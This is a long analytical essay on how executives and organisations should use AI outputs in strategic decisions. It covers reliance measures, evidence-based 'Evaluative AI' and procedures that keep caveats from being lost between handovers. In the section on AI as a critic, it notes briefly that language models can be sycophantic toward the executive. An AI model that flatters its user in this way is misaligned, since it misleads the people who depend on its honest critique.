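A company would learn very little from a simpler measure, such as how often its managers end up agreeing with the AI. In the example, the executive who scores 82 agrees with the model in 90 of the 100 cases: 60 where both were right, 10 where both were wrong, and 20 where she switched to its answer. The one who scores 79 agrees with it in 89. Agreement in 90 cases is compatible with scores from 70 to 90, depending on which 20 disagreements end with the executive switching. Someone who accepts everything agrees in all 100 cases and scores 80. The share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer has the same flaw. High ratings of trust also don't show that people can spot bad advice.

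Even counting the wrong outputs that people accept can overstate how often the model misleads them. The executive who scores 82 accepts 14 of the model's 20 wrong answers, but she had already made the same mistake in ten of those cases, so the model misled her in only four.

Raees and Papangelis find that ten of the 22 studies avoid this problem by using two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance corresponds to *a*, and relative self-reliance to *b*. Studies should report both, because a change that raises one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, people who saw example-based explanations were better at accepting correct advice than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they were worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

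High values of both *a* and *b* don't guarantee synergy. An executive with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.55 handles each kind of disagreement correctly more than half the time, but she and the model together score only 79.5.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it is based on outcomes. If an executive has no reason to doubt a model that is right 80% of the time, she should follow it, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance whenever the model turns out to be wrong.

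They instead compare people with a rational decision maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. Their baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average, which is 80 in the example. Their benchmark is the best expected score from choosing case by case with the available information. In the example, this would be 90 if the information always showed which answer was right, and less if it didn't.

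Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the benchmark is 90, a perfect chooser follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The executive who scores 82 also follows it in 20, so her level of reliance is right and all eight lost points are discrimination loss. The executive who scores 79 follows it in 19. A perfect chooser limited to 19 would score 89, so one of her 11 lost points is reliance loss and ten are discrimination loss.

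In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. A company would therefore barely help such people by telling them to trust the AI less.

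Executives should be careful about applying these studies to themselves. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, and most of the research involves tasks with a fixed right answer. A language model's strategy memo often addresses a question with no such answer, and the memo could be partly right.

### What the executive needs to see

If the executive has to judge when the model is wrong, the model's interface should help her do so. Supporters of this view usually want it to show a confidence level, an explanation, and a list of conditions under which the model is known to fail.

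Stated confidence should help because a model is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. Suppose that in 15 of the 30 disagreements the model reports high confidence, and it is right in 13 of them. In the other 15 it reports low confidence and is right in only seven. An executive who yields when confidence is high and holds firm when it is low will score

60 + 13 + 8 = 81.

Here *b* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.65. Without the confidence levels or any other way to tell the cases apart, her best policy would have been to accept everything and score 80. Comparing her confidence with the model's only works if the model is calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Campagner and colleagues point out that her confidence in her own answer also has to be higher when she is right. An executive who is equally sure of everything can't weigh her own view against the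 model's.

Explanations should raise both *a* and *b*. The usual rationale, described in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), is that people who understand why a system produced an output can better judge whether it is wrong and whether to act on it. If the explanation for a 70% forecast includes a rival's falling market share, which the executive hadn't heard about, she has a reason to defer to the forecast. If the explanation shows that the forecast relies mainly on smartphone ownership, and she knows that the regulator is about to restrict mobile payments, she has a reason to keep her own estimate. As Chen and colleagues' framework implies, she can only make this judgment because she already knows something about the market, which is why this view requires an informed human.

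A list of the model's known failure conditions should mainly raise *b*. A vendor might disclose that its model was not trained on data from any market with a state-owned competitor, or that its forecasts were much too optimistic during the last recession. An executive who recognises one of these conditions can override the model for a reason that others can check. The list may also raise *a*, because when none of the conditions applies she has less excuse for overriding the model on a hunch.

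Most explanations of an AI's recommendation describe which features of the case influenced it. Guo and colleagues argue that explanations should instead show how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, so that people can tell when it is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail. For the market entry, this might mean showing how earlier forecasts for similar countries turned out.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely led people to rely on AI appropriately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points but didn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues found that explanations can also increase people's trust in the AI and make them feel less responsible for the decision. Both effects were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

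### Strategic choices made only once

One objection is that no executive knows her own *a* and *b* for a decision like entering a new market. To estimate them, she would need many similar decisions, with a record of her judgment and the model's output before each one, and the right answer for each. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that, in general, people can measure complementarity directly only after the decisions are made. A board that stays out of the market may not be able to measure it even then. A director who claims to know when to overrule the model could be right, but the board has no direct way to check.

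Supporters can reply that a company can estimate *a* and *b* from the common parts of such decisions, such as licence dates and building costs, and from past decisions whose results are in. Its managers could write down each forecast before they see the model's, then record their final answer and the outcome. This would turn ordinary work into a judge-advisor study. The company could also check whether the managers' forecasts contain useful information that the model's don't. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a method for answering this kind of question.

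Estimating *b* would take a lot of forecasts. In the example, the human alone is right in only ten of 100 decisions, so an estimate of *b* = 0.6 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.3. With 1,000 forecasts, the margin would shrink to about 0.1. A large company could collect that many across all its managers, but not for each director separately.

Managers could also learn from the forecasts when to defer to the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked at trial-level data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals. They add that feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt. Unlike a director who chooses markets, a manager who forecasts licence dates will get such feedback.

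This reply is fairly convincing for the parts of a strategic decision but less so for the whole. Someone who can tell when a model is wrong about building costs may not be able to tell when it is wrong about how a rival will respond. Past strategic decisions resemble new ones more closely, but there are few of them, and directors who already know the outcomes can't reliably say what they would have thought at the time.

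In their version of an investment decision, Byun and Wilder suggest that an executive who doesn't know how good the model is should depart from her own judgement only if doing so would be justified under every assumption about the model's quality that she finds plausible. Suppose she gives the market entry a 50% chance of success, the model gives it 70%, and the company needs 57% to break even. A weighted average of the two forecasts passes 57% once the model has a weight of a little over a third, so she should enter only if she is confident that the model deserves at least that much weight. The more the model's errors tend to match her own, the less weight she can safely give it, and if they match closely enough, the rule is to keep to her own judgement.

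## The view that AI should supply evidence and leave the recommendation out

An executive who receives a recommendation has to decide how far to trust it. Supporters of the third view would rather give her evidence about her options and let her decide for herself. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a design of this kind called Evaluative AI.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you raise, but she never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience at a talk to choose between them, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The audience was choosing from a description, so the vote doesn't show which friend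 leads to better decisions. Miller himself expects that people in experiments will often choose the option that takes less work.

### Why a recommendation narrows the choice

Once software recommends an option, executives ask whether to accept the advice instead of asking what to do. Miller thinks people then tend to fixate on that option and stop considering others. If they reject the advice, they get no further help.

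Explaining a recommendation may not help an executive weigh the alternatives, because many explainable systems answer "why A instead of B?" only with reasons for A and against B. She doesn't learn what is wrong with A or good about B, and she can't compare B with C. Miller regards such one-sided explanations as persuasion.

Miller compares several designs by whether they help people identify options, see the possible outcomes of each, judge how likely those outcomes are, work out how they would affect stakeholders, make trade-offs, and understand how the tool works and when it fails. He judges that a recommendation alone helps only with outcomes and likelihoods, and only for the option it names. Cognitive forcing, such as making people answer before they see the AI's answer, also helps them think of options, but Miller objects that the AI still gives a recommendation, only later. He credits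 his own proposal, Evaluative AI, with everything except helping people work out the effects on stakeholders. These ratings are Miller's own, and he reports no trial of Evaluative AI.

### Abductive reasoning

Miller bases the design on abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. In the account he takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, a person notices something surprising and thinks of possible explanations. She looks for evidence for and against each one, then adopts the explanation that best fits the evidence. If new evidence turns up, she reopens the question.

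A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis with an explanation has to use this kind of reasoning to work out why the software produced that diagnosis. Miller wants her to use it to explain the patient's symptoms instead.

Miller doesn't want decision-makers to suppress their intuition, however. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggests that experts use intuition to narrow down the possibilities and then check them one at a time. Miller also cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best performers quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A good tool would therefore let people start with a hunch and make it easy to find evidence against it.

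Miller's prototype helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible conditions without ranking them, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, it shows the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence for that diagnosis, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

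### One acquisition on two screens

Suppose a company that makes hospital beds is considering buying a small firm that makes patient-monitoring software. The bed company's model gives a 60% chance that the purchase will pay off. Compared with walking away, the company would gain $50m if the purchase succeeds and lose $50m if it fails, so the expected value of buying is +$10m.

A recommendation screen first shows the chief executive the word "Buy" and the figure 60%. Below it are two reasons: the software firm's revenue has grown by 30% a year, and many hospitals that buy the beds have asked for monitoring. She wonders about licensing the software instead, so she asks why the system recommends buying. The answer is that a licence would leave the firm free to supply her rivals. That is a good reason, but the screen doesn't show the advantages of a licence. She now has to either accept the advice,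 in which case the board will probably spend its meeting discussing whether to agree, or reject it and start again.

An evaluative screen could start with the problem that prompted the idea, the company's loss of hospital contracts. The chief executive suggests that hospitals want beds with built-in monitoring, or that the company's prices are too high. The tool lists evidence from past bids for and against each explanation. Most of the lost contracts went to rivals that offered monitoring, but a few went to cheaper rivals that didn't. She concludes that the lack of monitoring is the main problem.

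She then enters two options, buying the firm and licensing its software. The tool adds a joint venture, and it greys out developing the software in-house because similar projects have taken the company four years. Her hunch is to buy, so she opens that option first. The evidence for it is the same as on the other screen. The evidence against it is that two of the software firm's three largest contracts end within a year, and that most of the engineers left after the company's last acquisition. She then opens the licensing option, which would cost less and be easier to get out of, but rivals could buy a licence too.

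Next she asks what would happen if the two contracts lapsed, and the case for buying becomes much weaker. This gives her an idea that wasn't on the list, to buy the firm but pay part of the price only if those customers renew. She also adds that the founder told her over lunch he wants to retire, a fact the tool didn't have. She then records her choice, the evidence on both sides, and why she rejected the other options. Miller recommends keeping such a record so that people can re-evaluate the decision later.

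Abductive reasoning fits the first part of this process, finding the cause, better than the rest. The lost contracts have a cause, just as a lesion does, but several of the options might work and none of them is the "true" one. The executive can still use Miller's method by treating each option as a hypothesis about what would solve the problem.

The two designs can also resemble each other. A recommendation screen could list the expiring contracts as a reason against its own advice, and an evaluative tool still influences the executive through the options it greys out and the facts it lists. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry that AI insights may displace people's own ideas if they arrive while people are still working out what they think. They have no data on this, but they point to research in which people who saw others' insights too early risked focusing on them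 without checking them properly. As an easy precaution, the chief executive can write down her own explanations and options before the tool adds any.

### Theories about futures with no precedent

Past bids and acquisitions are less helpful when an executive wants to do something that nobody has done before. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that the most valuable strategic decisions are often like this. They support the theory-based view of strategy, in which executives create value by acting on their own causal theories. Such a theory describes a possible future, what would bring it about, and which experiments would help. It often starts with a belief that existing data don't support or even contradict. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry.

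Proponents of this view use the Wright brothers as their main example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that humans couldn't either. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in front of large crowds nine weeks before the Wrights succeeded in 1903. Anyone predicting the Wrights' chances from this record would have put them close to zero.

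The Wrights instead studied why earlier attempts had failed, and decided they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes and sizes. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Their belief in flight led them to produce data that nobody had before.

This example shows a weakness of Evaluative AI as well as of recommendations. If the Wrights had asked such a tool for evidence on whether humans could fly, it would have listed LeConte's argument about birds and a series of crashes as evidence against, and very little as evidence for. They would have done better to ask it what was known about lift. Similarly, an executive with an unprecedented plan could ask for evidence about each obstacle and for the cheapest way to test whether she can overcome it.

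Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a favourable example and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Any director can defend a pet project by saying that the data to support it don't exist yet. A reasonable response is to ask the director for a cheap test that could show the idea to be wrong, as the Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests could have done.

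Felin and Holweg also argue that if rivals all use the same AI tools, they will probably end up with similar strategies, and none will gain an advantage. They suggest that a firm adapt the tools to its own theory and private data. They accept that AI is well suited to routine decisions and might serve as a "sparring" partner for rare ones.

### Tests of AI-written strategies

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim's *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* gives some evidence that language models can do more than this. The researchers took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up accelerator. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

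On average, the evaluators rated the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The higher ratings came from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected, while the two versions of the five accepted plans received similar ratings. In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who had judged them.

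Felin and Holweg could accept these results without changing their minds. The entrepreneurs had already identified the problem, and that step may require most of the originality. The investors also rated written plans, so the study doesn't show which ventures would have succeeded. But current models are much more capable than GPT-3.5, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) bring the two sides closer together. Todd Zenger, who developed the theory-based view with Felin, is a co-author. The paper ranks strategic questions by how much causal reasoning each requires. The easiest is what will happen if a trend continues. The second is what a familiar action would do, and the third is what would happen if the firm tried something that has only worked elsewhere. The hardest is what new causal model would make a desired future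 possible, which is what the Wrights had to work out. Csaszar and colleagues think humans remain central to answering this last question, at least for now.

But they also argue that organisations will delegate decisions to AI wherever they can verify that it performs well, even if it doesn't reason like a strategist. Speech recognition, for example, improved as engineers relied less on linguists' theories and more on data. AI's performance at strategy is harder to verify because feedback is slow, and Csaszar and colleagues say the field still lacks shared benchmarks.

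In one study they describe, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared humans with eight language models at finding analogies for business problems. The models rarely missed a valid analogy but often offered spurious ones, while the humans often overlooked valid analogies but rarely misapplied them. The results suggest a division of labour similar to Miller's, in which an executive could ask a model for a long list of precedents and cross out the ones that don't fit.

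### AI as a critic of the executive's draft

An executive can also ask an ordinary chatbot to criticise her plan. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tried this with a plan for a business school that had received $1 billion and wanted to focus on technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum based on current trends might soon be out of date, that investing in students' start-ups could be unethical, and that an unusual school might have trouble getting accredited.

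They give two reasons for using AI this way. Skilled staff need days to write a thorough critique, so AI makes it practical to get one more often. Staff may also be afraid to contradict a chief executive, and that fear doesn't apply to a language model. The second reason is weaker than it sounds because models can be sycophantic, although asking explicitly for objections may help.

The objections to the business school were plausible, but the example doesn't show that they would improve a decision. A chatbot that can produce 15 objections to this plan could probably produce 15 to the opposite plan too, so the executive can't judge the plan by how many objections it gets. She has to find out which are true and which matter. It would also be sensible to ask for the strongest objections to doing nothing.

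Dissent from a chatbot may also be less independent than it looks. In *Felipe Csaszar on AI in strategy, AI evaluations of startups, improving foresight* (2026), an episode of the podcast Thriving on Overload, Csaszar suggests creating a "virtual board of directors" with different kinds of expertise. If five real directors were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 84% of the time. A majority of five equally accurate characters simulated by one model would be right only 70% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. Real directors share some errors too, but they haven't all learned from the same training data. Most of the prompts that Byun and Wilder tried did little to reduce shared errors, so giving each character a job title may not help much.

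An AI critic also works from the executive's own account of the decision. If the chief executive of the hospital-bed company gives a chatbot only her draft, its response may challenge the price, but it can't take into account that the engineers left after the last acquisition unless she included that. It may well leave her claim that hospitals want monitoring unchallenged. A finance director who opposed the deal could bring up facts that aren't in the draft and keep objecting after the meeting.

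The chief executive could reduce this problem by giving the chatbot the original bid records and asking what conclusions they support before she shows it her plan. She could also use a second model from another company, though it may have learned from much of the same public text. Csaszar and colleagues report a different suggestion from the sociologist James Evans, who thinks AI should expose productive disagreement within an organisation. For example, it could compare memos written separately by the heads of sales and finance and point out where their assumptions conflict.

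### The costs of leaving the recommendation out

Evaluative AI takes more time and effort to use than a recommendation. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a human is accountable and has time to explore the options. A bank couldn't use it to approve card payments. Even with an acquisition, a busy executive might only skim the evidence. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, but he hopes that control over the process will engage them more.

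Extra material can also make people's thinking shallower. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which access to a language model led people to consider strategic problems more broadly but in less depth, without improving their foresight. The experiment didn't test Miller's design, but an evaluative tool that produced long lists of evidence could have the same effect.

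Another cost is that people can read the evidence selectively. Miller suggests that tools could show how strongly each fact counts for or against an option. One way to do this is to compare how likely the fact would be if the option were going to succeed with how likely it would be if the option were going to fail. Suppose half of all purchases like the hospital-bed company's pay off, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The software firm's growth is twice as likely before a success as before a failure, and the requests from hospitals are three times as likely. The expiring contracts and the earlier loss of engineers are each half as likely. If these facts are independent of one another, the odds of success become

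1 × 2 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 1.5,

which is the model's 60%. A chief executive who wanted the deal and ignored the two unfavourable facts would get odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. A sceptic who ignored the two favourable ones would get odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. Both could claim to have consulted the evidence, whereas a recommendation would at least have confronted them with the 60%.

An executive who reads all the evidence fairly still has to combine it, and Dawes found that people do this badly. Withholding a good recommendation can therefore make decisions less accurate. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, evidence that raised the executive's score from 70 to 77 would still leave it below the 80 the company would get by following the model. Leaving the recommendation out makes most sense when the model has a poor record or none, and the executive has a lot of information that the model lacks.

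Miller mentions a possible compromise, in which the tool alerts the executive only after she has chosen, and only if its output favours another option by more than a set amount. The executive would do her own thinking first and still find out if the model strongly favoured something else. The company would have to set the threshold. If it chose 75%, a chief executive who turned down the software firm would never learn that the model had slightly favoured buying it.

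## The view that the organisation's procedure matters most

An executive can treat a model's output sensibly and still decide badly if important information was lost before the output reached her. In a large company, several people and AI systems may rework an analysis before the board votes on it. Supporters of this view think organisations should worry most about the handovers between these people and systems. They don't have to settle whether models or executives judge better, because neither can take account of a missing fact.

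### How a condition disappears

Hill calls the problem qualification attrition. By qualifications he means anything that affects whether a decision is justified, including assumptions, doubts, the origin of the data and objections from colleagues. People may weaken or drop these each time they rework an analysis, even if everyone does their job competently. Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, in which the people who approve a decision can't find, understand or dispute some of the grounds for it.

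This could easily happen in the market-entry example, where the model gave a 70% chance of success and entering was worth $9m on average. Suppose that the 70% applied only if a local supplier kept working with the company. The analyst thought there was a 70% chance that it would, and only a 20% chance that the entry would succeed if it didn't. The overall chance of success is then

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55,

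or 55%, and the expected value of entering is

0.55 × $30m − 0.45 × $40m = $16.5m − $18m = −$1.5m.

The company should therefore stay out. But the directors may never see the figures that show this.

The analyst's 40-page report gives all three probabilities. A language model condenses it to one page, which gives a 70% chance of success "assuming current supply arrangements continue". The summary is accurate but omits the 30% chance that those arrangements will end. The strategy manager then writes a briefing that compares five possible markets. She puts 70% in the table and lists supply among the risks, next to exchange rates and regulation. The company secretary drafts a board paper asking the directors to approve an entry with a 70% chance of success, comfortably above the 57% needed to break even. The directors check the arithmetic, find no mistake and approve the entry.

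They have also lost the chance to do something about the supplier. A contract that guaranteed its cooperation would bring the expected value back to $9m, so a company that would otherwise stay out should be willing to pay up to $9m for one. Even finding out beforehand whether the supplier will stay would be worth up to 0.7 × $9m = $6.3m, because the company could then enter only if the supplier was staying.

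Hill distinguishes qualification attrition from shortening. The board paper could have kept everything that mattered in one line: 55% overall, 70% if the supplier stays, and 20% if it leaves. A board that received all 40 pages might still have missed that the overall figure depended on the supplier.

The problem is much older than AI. In 2004, Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence that preceded the Iraq war. He found that several key judgements by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect the limitations of the intelligence behind them. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), of the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), recount the case in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*.

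Hill thinks AI could make things worse by adding steps, speeding them up and producing text that looks complete. If each handover independently has a 90% chance of preserving a particular condition, the condition has a 73% chance of surviving three handovers and a 35% chance of surviving ten. These figures are illustrative, but an organisation that passes text from one AI system to another could reach ten handovers without anyone noticing.

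People also leave out uncertainty when they present results. A study described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* found that some experts who showed model results directly to laypeople made the future look so certain that their audience no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who used the results selectively, to preserve an appropriate level of uncertainty, kept their role. Because these experts had an interest in preserving uncertainty, they may not have preserved the right amount.

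### Hill's four tasks

Hill gives organisations four tasks to prevent this. Different people can do them, so executives mainly need to make sure somebody does each one and that the results reach whoever approves the decision.

Setting boundaries means deciding what each AI system may do, under which assumptions, and when staff must refer a matter to someone more senior or stop using the system. The company might let the language model summarise reports but not verify them. It might use the forecasting model to rank markets, but require fresh analysis before risking $40m. Hill warns that permission for a narrow use can turn into permission for a wider one without anyone noticing. Somebody therefore needs the power to interrupt the work when this happens.

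Challenging the framing means questioning the assumptions, exclusions and values that turned a messy situation into a particular question. Hill thinks it isn't enough to ask a model to argue the opposite case. In the example, a purchasing manager who phoned the supplier would help more than three extra forecasts that all assumed it would stay. Such challenges may be getting rarer. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* reports a survey of UK executives by the technology firm Confluent, in which 46% said they now relied more on AI than on colleagues' advice. Because the executives were describing themselves, and a technology firm ran the survey, this is weak evidence of what happens in meetings.

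Calibrating reliance means weighting each person's and system's contribution by the evidence that they are good at this task. The company won't know for years whether the entry has worked, so Hill suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime. Here, the company could find out within months whether the supplier had renewed its contract.

Authorising with answerability means that whoever approves a decision knows the important doubts, has a real opportunity to change or refuse it, and can explain it to somebody entitled to ask. A signature alone doesn't achieve this, because the approver may not know enough to question a recommendation, or the recommendation may take effect unless someone objects. Hill thinks that if an organisation can't adequately explain the grounds for a decision to its approvers, it may do better to make a smaller or more reversible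 commitment than to write more documentation.

Hill's account does not require executives to inspect every output, so someone who wants the model to decide can accept it and apply it to the choice of model and rules.

Hill has a theory but no data showing that these tasks improve decisions. He suggests an experiment in which people approve or reject proposals supported by the same analysis, which some would see with its qualifications and others without them. If the gap doesn't lead to more poorly grounded decisions when the quality of the analysis and people's reliance on it are equal, he would regard his account as a useful synthesis of older ideas. Comparing companies would be harder, because they may apply more governance to difficult decisions, which could make good procedures look harmful.

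### Which conditions to keep

A board can't read every caveat. The supplier example looks easy partly because it contains only one, whereas a real 40-page report might contain 50. Hill accepts that preserving every detail would make it impossible to approve anything, and that too many checks can cause delay and defensive paperwork.

An analyst could choose which conditions to keep by asking whether the decision would change if each one failed, and how likely that is. If the supplier left, entering would have an expected value of

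0.2 × $30m − 0.8 × $40m = −$26m.

The company should enter only if the supplier has at least a 74% chance of staying, but the analyst estimated 70%. That condition belongs in the first paragraph of the board paper. A shift in exchange rates that took $1m off the gain would have reduced the original $9m only to $8.3m, so it could go in an annex.

People who would let the model decide have a simpler remedy, which is for the analyst to enter the supplier's chances into the model and let the 57% rule settle the matter, so that nothing can get lost in the documents. That would have worked here and would probably be the best solution for any condition with a number attached. It is less useful for a colleague's suspicion that the supplier is negotiating with a rival, or for an objection to what the company counts as success.

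### Rating each part before judging the whole

The Mediating Assessments Protocol structures decision meetings so that awkward facts are harder to ignore. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) adapts it from structured job interviews. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. A simple average of these scores predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the separate scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

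To use the protocol for an acquisition, a company first chooses the few questions that matter most, such as whether the target's managers are competent. Its staff answer each question in a separate chapter of a report, using only the evidence on that question. Each chapter ends with a rating of how strongly the evidence supports or counts against the deal, regardless of the topic's importance. The directors then go through the chapters in order, each forming their own view of a rating before they discuss it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has all the ratings, unless something like accounting fraud ends the discussion early.

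Kahneman and colleagues describe a problem very similar to qualification attrition. As enthusiasm for a deal grows, people may ignore a serious issue or move it to an appendix, while the target's attractions become more prominent. Fixing the questions in advance makes this harder. In the market-entry example, a chapter on supply with its own rating would at least have brought the supplier to the directors' attention.

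But the protocol could also hide why the supplier matters. The chapter on demand might get a strong rating because of the 70%, and the chapter on supply a middling one, but neither rating would show that the 70% falls to 20% if the supplier leaves. Kahneman and colleagues leave such interactions to the directors' judgement in the final discussion. They also advise against giving the ratings fixed weights, because executives reject systems that leave no room for intuition. Anyone persuaded by Dawes would expect the directors to combine the ratings badly. A chapter on what the main forecast depends on would be a sensible addition.

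Dozens of studies support structured interviews over unstructured ones, but there is much less evidence for applying the same idea to strategy. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol and now scores founders by comparing them with others it has met. Its staff said the new process saved time and had led to better decisions about several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues admit that measuring the effects will take years.

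A company that uses a language model would need to take care to keep the assessments separate. If the model writes and rates every chapter in one conversation, a favourable assessment of demand could affect what it writes about supply. Using a new session for each chapter would help, though the model's general biases could still affect every chapter.

### Effective challenge in banks

US banks have had detailed guidance on checking their models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the principle of "effective challenge", under which objective experts examine a model critically and get its problems fixed.

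The experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Standing is probably the easiest of the three to neglect. A junior analyst who noticed that the supplier condition had disappeared might be knowledgeable and independent, but unable to delay a paper that the chief executive wanted the board to approve that afternoon.

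The regulators also warn that an accurate model can be risky if people misapply it, and that several models can fail together if they share data or assumptions. If a bank has to use a model before finishing its checks, the regulators consider it good practice to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. They apply the same principles to vendor software, even though a vendor may not show the bank its code or data.

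The guidance doesn't bind banks, and the regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), because both are new and changing quickly. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic too. If a bank were considering the market entry, the guidance would apply to the forecasting model, but not to the language model that shortened the report or the spreadsheet that turned 70% into $9m. The supplier condition was weakened mostly in the steps that the guidance excludes, and for now banks have to devise their own controls for those steps. According to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management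 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic AI.

### Briefing ministers and commanders

Ministers depend on even longer chains of analysis than most boards. Hughes and colleagues studied what ministers need from AI-based intelligence by running an exercise in which 16 senior British officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning system's output.

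The participants examined these assessments much more sceptically than they would normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to say what had caused it, and thought its output could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it, and one participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. The group was small and knew that researchers were watching, so ministers in a real crisis might be less careful.

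Hughes and colleagues recommend briefings in layers. Everyone would receive an assessment that a non-specialist can understand, and those who wanted more could ask for technical details about the system's performance. Experts would also offer short briefings just before important meetings. The analyst who writes an assessment would remain responsible for taking the AI system's limitations into account.

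Some of their advice is harder to reconcile with Hill's. They want analysts to reduce a model's error rates and data sources to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. A minister with ten minutes to read can use a single rating, but she may see the same one whether the analysts doubt the whole model or just one fact that a phone call could settle. Even if the directors had the correct figure of 55% for the market entry, they would not know from it that they should talk to the supplier. They might learn that from the technical annex, but only if somebody asked for it.

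British intelligence analysts also use agreed words for probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) divides the scale into seven ranges and assigns terms to each. This is better than letting everyone decide what "likely" means, but with only seven ranges, 55% and 70% could get the same label even though they are on opposite sides of the company's break-even point. The UK government also warns analysts against statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without making it clear. An analyst could follow this rule and keep the supplier condition by saying how likely the supplier is to stay, and how likely success is if it stays and if it leaves.

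*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts more emphasis on controlling when people use the software. Its recommendations concern operational command, where officers must combine a lot of information quickly, but most would suit other organisations. It recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system, and adjust its settings as conditions change. Operators should train on the system's limitations, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer should record software flaws and users' mistakes.

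These are mostly ways of setting boundaries and calibrating reliance, in Hill's terms. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A system might calculate a missile's path very well but have little basis for predicting what an enemy commander will do, because data from wars are scarce and enemies try to deceive. An officer who sees both predictions on the same screen might not notice the difference unless a procedure requires somebody to point it out.

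### What the EU AI Act requires

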